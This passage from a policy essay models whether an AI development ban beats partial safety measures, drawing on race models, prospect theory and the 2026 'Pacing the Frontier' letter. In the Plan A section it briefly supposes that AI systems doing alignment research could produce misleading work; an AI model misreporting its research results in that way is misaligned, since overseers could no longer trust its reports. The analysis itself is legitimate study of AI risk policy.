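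Some of his optimism is out of date, because it rested partly on the best models of the time having received very little reinforcement learning. He expected that situation to get worse, and developers now use much more reinforcement learning. But his main point requires only a moderate chance of survival. Halving the hazard rate raises the chance of survival by 17 percentage points if it starts at 50%, by about 8 if it starts at 10%, and by one if it starts at 1%.

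### A ban against a small but certain cut

A fair comparison has to account for the chance that each measure happens. In the two-rate model with λ and μ both at 5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. A partial measure that is certain to happen and permanently lowers the hazard rate by a tenth, to 4.5%, reduces that chance to 4.5/9.5, or 47.4%, which is 2.6 percentage points lower.

The ban has an assumed 10% chance of adoption. While it holds, there is no hazard, but it has a 5% yearly chance of lapsing and a 3% yearly chance that something ends the danger for good. Once it lapses, the original rates return. If governments adopt it:

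Chance that the danger ends during the ban = 3/(3 + 5) = 37.5%

Chance of catastrophe = 62.5% × 50% = 31.25%

If adopted, the ban saves 18.75 points, about seven times the 2.6 points that the small cut saves. But with only a 10% chance of adoption, the ban saves 1.9 points on average, less than the small cut. The ban saves more on average if its chance of adoption is above about 14%.

These inputs are all assumptions, though some are easier to defend than others. A 5% yearly chance of lapsing gives the ban an average life of up to 20 years, between the lifespans of the Iran deal and the START treaties. Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades, partly because a new government might pull out. The ending rate is lower during the ban because researchers couldn't study stronger models. Countries would also have to agree on when to allow development again. Carlsmith points out that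 a convincing safety case may contain technical secrets, which no government would want to show to a rival's inspectors.

The chance of adoption is the hardest to estimate, and it can change. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country then has reason to race if it expects the other to race, and otherwise to hold back. A ban could therefore fail simply because everyone believes it is impossible.

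### What changes the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how likely adoption must be for the ban to save more than the certain cut.

| Assumption changed | Points saved by the ban at 10% adoption | Points saved by the one-tenth cut | Ban wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.6 | 14% |
| Ban never lapses | 5.0 | 2.6 | 5% |
| Ban lapses at 2% a year | 3.0 | 2.6 | 9% |
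| Danger ends at 1% a year during the ban | 0.8 | 2.6 | 32% |
| Secret projects add a 1% yearly hazard during the ban | 1.1 | 2.6 | 24% |
| Governments take five years to adopt the ban | 1.1 | 2.6 | 23% |
| Chance of catastrophe is 70% after a lapse | 0.6 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Hazard rate without a ban is 1% a year | 0.6 | 1.4 | 23% |
| Hazard rate without a ban is 20% a year | 3.0 | 1.7 | 6% |

The ban's value depends heavily on how long it lasts and what happens after it lapses. If the ban has a 10% chance of being adopted, it does better than the cut once its yearly chance of lapsing falls below 2.7%, an average life of 37 years. But if rebound after a lapse raised the later chance of catastrophe to 80%, even a ban certain to be adopted would save nothing.

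Governments could make a lapse less dangerous by dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues considered this but chose a milder treaty so that people could keep using current AI. If a lapse were followed by ten more safe years, each with a 3% chance of ending the danger, the ban would reduce the risk by 2.7 percentage points at 10% adoption, slightly more than the cut would.

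Pessimism about the yearly hazard favours the ban, though pessimism about other inputs may not. If the hazard is high, cutting it by a tenth does little, while a ban removes it completely for a time. With the other inputs unchanged, a ban with a 10% chance of adoption is better than the cut once the hazard rate exceeds about 9% a year.

Pessimism about alignment has a different effect. Suppose the ending rate is 1% a year without a ban and 0.6% with one, the same proportion as before. The ban then needs a slightly higher chance of adoption, 17%, because it will probably lapse before anyone finds a solution. But if the ban made possible another way to end the risk, such as the biotechnology for raising human intelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, the ending rate with the ban might stay at 3%. A 5% chance of adoption would then be enough.

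The comparison also depends on the partial measure's size and certainty. A guaranteed cut of about 7% in the hazard rate would match the 1.9 points expected from a ban with a 10% chance of adoption. That ban would save more in expectation than a one-tenth cut if the cut had less than a 71% chance of happening. Halving the hazard rate saves 16.7 points, and the ban would need an 89% chance of adoption to match that.

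The ban is worth more to people who care mostly about the next few years, because it does the most good while it is new. If only catastrophes in the first ten years count, the ban saves 2.5 points at 10% adoption, almost as much as the 2.6 points saved by the one-tenth cut.

An agreement like Plan A accepts some danger in return for faster alignment research. Suppose the AIs it allows carry a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agreement has the same 5% yearly chance of lapsing as the ban. Once adopted, it makes catastrophe less likely than the ban does only if the yearly chance of ending the danger is above 5.2% while the agreement lasts, compared with 3% under the ban. At 10% a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 22%, against 31% under the ban. Plan A relies on millions of very capable AIs making that much difference. If their alignment work turned out to be misleading,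 the ban would be safer.

Governments may not have to choose between a ban and a partial measure. If the one-tenth cut is certain and the ban still has a 10% chance of adoption, the two together save 4.4 points, almost as much as the sum of their separate benefits. This assumes that adopting the partial measure doesn't change the chance of a later ban.

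## Judging whether partial measures help or hinder a lasting solution

The last calculation assumed that adopting a partial measure doesn't change the chance of a later ban. Most earlier ones assumed that developers don't change their plans as the technology becomes safer or more dangerous. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Developers may take more risks once they have safer methods. Voters who have seen one rule pass may want a stronger one, or may think the problem is solved.

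### When safer methods make developers go faster

Suppose a developer's profit is proportional to its speed, v, but it loses everything in a catastrophe. If each unit of speed adds r to the cumulative hazard, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−rv), and the expected payoff is proportional to v × e^(−rv). That payoff is highest when v = 1/r. At that speed the cumulative hazard is 1 whatever r is, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. If safer methods halve r, the developer maximizes its payoff by doubling its speed, which leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged.

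The safety gain disappears here because profit grows without limit as speed increases. If profit instead approaches a ceiling, following 1 − e^(−v), the best speed is ln(1 + 1/r). The table shows the chance of catastrophe in both cases when safer methods lower r from an assumed 0.5 to 0.25.

| Profit from speed | Old methods | Safer methods, same speed | Safer methods, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
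| Proportional to speed | 63% | 39% | 63% |
| Levels off | 42% | 24% | 33% |

In the second case, the developer goes 46% faster and loses half of the safety gain. A rule that held the developer's speed constant would preserve the whole gain in both cases.

Competition strengthens this effect, because a company can always gain something by getting further ahead of its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of such competition. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

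If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each picks s = μ/(en), capped at 1. The next table applies the paper's formulas with an illustrative μ of 1.5.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 44% | 40% |

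Fewer teams and less enmity lower the chance of disaster here. Information about rivals' progress raises it, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good, because quitting would give up the chance to win and still leave them exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival.

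Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because developers can do more safety work alongside capability research. So the same subsidy might improve safety in a concentrated industry but reduce it in a crowded one.

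A safety gain can even do net harm. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh in which safety advances at a fixed speed, two firms can either keep level with safety at no risk or race ahead of it. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and that the hazard is the same however far ahead the firms get. The model's formulas then give two thresholds:

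- If the hazard is above 10% a year, pacing is stable and an all-out race isn't.
- Between 5% and 10%, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Below 5%, permanent pacing breaks down, because each firm does better by racing.

Suppose safer methods cut the hazard of being ahead from 12% to 4% a year. Two firms that would have paced at no risk may then race, which would raise the chance of disaster within ten years from zero to 33%. Faster safety progress has the opposite effect. If safety advanced 70% as fast as a racing firm instead of half as fast, the thresholds would fall to 3% and 6%, and pacing could last even at a 4% hazard.

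A lower hazard also makes pacing more vulnerable to secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a new model becomes public, during which its developer can build a hidden lead. If firms discount profits at 25% a year, pacing survives delays of up to about 2.4 years when the hazard is 7%, but only about six months when it is 5.5%.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts numbers on a race between three companies. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but only one can win the prize of commercial leadership. Being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a company's odds against it by 2.5. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least:

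Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the reward for arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If one rule set the pace for all three companies, delay would be worthwhile down to 0.0025, because no company would fall behind the others by waiting. Gan chose κ so that the companies would race at the assumed full speed, so the size of this gap is as much an assumption as a result.

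In that race, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies didn't change speed. But they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Most of the benefit therefore remains, much more than in the simple example where profit is proportional to speed.

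Restraint by a single company also achieves less than it seems to. If one of the three companies in Gan's model almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. The same restraint by all three would lower the risk to 6%, though only by stretching the takeoff period to 69 months. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, though, rivals can speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what every company keeps.

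The models reach different conclusions about openness because they differ in what companies can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, information makes the race more dangerous because teams choose their precautions once and can use it only to judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh find that information helps firms pace, because they can use it to catch a rival breaking away. Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings at once, since nobody could then get ahead. But publishing everything would also help foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

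How much of a safety gain survives depends on what limits a developer's speed. If a developer is short of chips, safer methods can't make it go much faster, so most of the gain survives. If it is holding back for fear of a catastrophe, safer methods remove part of its reason to wait. A developer that ignores the danger has no caution to relax, so it keeps the whole gain. Safer methods are therefore most useful where developers ignore the danger, although such developers are worrying for other reasons.

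These models assume that companies calculate their best response, but people under pressure may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experimental counterpart to *Racing to the Precipice*, put people in a race where unsafe development was faster but risky. Falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. If companies behave the same way, a rule that slows only the careful ones could make them less careful.

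### Crowding out and stepping stones

A modest measure can also reduce political support for a stronger one. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this with a nudge that signs households up for green electricity unless they opt out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, support for a carbon tax was lower when the nudge was also on offer. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told people how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax.

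These experiments are only loosely comparable to AI policy. They measured opinions at one moment, whereas the public can watch a real policy succeed or fail over years. Signing households up for green electricity also creates nothing that would help run a carbon tax, but an AI reporting rule would give a government inspectors and data that it could use to enforce a pause. Survey experiments like these can show whether a partial measure crowds out support for a stronger one, but they can't detect the benefit of having those inspectors and data.

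In the last section's example, the partial measure permanently cut the hazard rate by a tenth, which lowered the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 47.4%. The ban, if adopted, lowered it from 50% to 31%. The table shows how far the partial measure could reduce the ban's chance of adoption before it did net harm.

| Chance of a ban without the partial measure | Lowest chance at which the measure still helps |
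|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% |

If a ban is unlikely, the partial measure is worth having even if it eliminates any chance of a ban. If the ban has an even chance, lowering that chance by 12 percentage points is enough to cancel the partial measure's benefit. The partial measure could also make a ban more likely. If it raised the ban's chance from 10% to 20%, the two together would reduce the risk by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 if the chance stayed at 10%.

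The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could become either a substitute for stronger rules or a step towards them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Each promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so under Gan's model, it wouldn't slow the race. But its text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn these steps into law. Auditors with years of practice would make such a law easier to enforce, but audits that only reassure people could make it harder to pass. Since the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, voters may find it hard to tell whether the audits do more than reassure them.

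Hagmann and colleagues' last result suggests that politicians who support a modest AI rule can take an easy precaution by saying plainly how much of the danger the rule leaves in place.

### Paying extra for certainty

People also tend to overvalue measures that promise to remove a risk completely. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of people took the certain prize. When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, so that people chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the larger prize. Kahneman and Tversky called this extra weight on certain outcomes the certainty effect.

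Another of their questions is closer to the choice between a ban and a partial measure. People imagined a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and had to choose before it began whether they would then get 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. The overall odds are the same as in the choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, yet 78% now picked the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the 3,000 as certain. Someone who says that only a ban would end the danger may be making the same mistake, by assuming that governments have already adopted the ban when comparing it with a partial measure as it would work in practice.

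In 1987, W. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber found a similar pattern with real products. They asked shoppers how much more they would pay for safer versions of an insecticide and a toilet-bowl cleaner. Shoppers offered more for the step that eliminated the risk of an injury than for earlier steps of the same size.

There are sound reasons to place extra value on eliminating the last of a risk. When a catastrophe could happen before the danger is permanently ended, removing the last percentage point of the hazard rate lowers the overall chance of catastrophe the most. Ending a danger also saves the cost of guarding against it and removes the worry that the remaining risk has been measured wrongly. The bias is any preference for zero risk that remains after accounting for these benefits.

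One way to judge partial measures is to compare how much they reduce the total risk. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in two independent ways, with assumed chances of 5% and 30%. Eliminating the smaller danger lowers the total risk from 33.5% to 30%. Cutting the larger one from 30% to 20% instead lowers the total to 24%, a reduction nearly three times as large, even though both dangers remain.

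Carlsmith sees a related problem in proposals to lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming scientific consensus. If other threats have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, waiting ten years to remove the last half percentage point of AI risk adds about twice as much risk as it removes.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter says that AI may soon automate AI research, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy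 Network says that many of the signatories he had talked to want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Agreement among ordinary staff is harder to judge, because senior people were overrepresented among the signers and people who didn't sign may still agree.

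The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the letter's case in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It found some evidence that companies are close to automating AI research. It considered the dangers plausible but hard to measure, and called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. It would define pacing as a conditional rule. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to shift computing power and staff to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress under such a rule could still be much faster than it is today.

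Fist and colleagues propose 23 preparatory measures, including more money for the government's AI testing centre and research into ways of verifying what data centres are doing. They want measures that cost little if the danger proves small and that don't put careful companies at a disadvantage. They worry that without preparation, if AI causes serious harm, an alarmed public may demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. A ban would slow AI research but also block the use of AI to solve other problems.

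Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter is too soft. He writes that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would close it at once. He objects in particular to the letter's references to security measures and oversight, because they could lead readers to think that ordinary methods can handle superintelligence. Hagmann and colleagues found this false hope in their experiments. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter understates the danger but thinks fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded version.

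Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that the other signatories they know are sincere. Bueno de Mesquita's answer is better because it doesn't depend on sincerity. A company may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to cut corners, so its support can be self-interested and still make everyone safer. Such rules could still keep new competitors out, depending on their details.

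The letter itself lowers no hazard, so it adds no safety that developers could offset by moving faster. They could still hurry if they expect a later slowdown rule to freeze their relative positions, since each would have a reason to get ahead before it starts. For a rough estimate, suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger proves severe, in which case pacing would lower the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 20%. If having the tools ready raises the chance of pacing in time from 10% to 40%, they lower the overall risk by 2.7 percentage points. The tools would do net harm only if the extra hurry raised the risk by more than that.

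Some early evidence suggests that the letter works as a stepping stone. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) cites the letter alongside a call for mandatory rules, which go further than anything the letter asks for. One politician's statement is weak evidence, and he might have wanted those rules anyway. The letter may also change what companies expect of one another. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where either racing or pacing can last, a public sign that rivals would rather pace could help companies settle on pacing. The two countries in Carlsmith's example could settle on restraint in the same way.

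Carlsmith supports "building the brakes" but worries about how governments might use them. A badly designed slowdown could cause a backlash or make AI safety a partisan issue without making anyone safer, which would increase opposition to a later, better proposal. He worries more about the concentration of power. An international ban only has to be enforced, but if a scheme also permits safety research and approves new systems, someone has to decide who may build what. These features make a pause useful, but they also tend to put more control in a few hands.

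Leaving companies alone carries a similar danger. Fist and colleagues point out that a company with automated research could develop AI far more capable than anything the public can use, and gain great economic or political power from it. Governments could begin with tools that give nobody control over development, such as incident reports and ways of verifying how data centres use their chips. Before a slowdown became urgent, they would still need to decide which body should approve more capable systems and who could overrule it.
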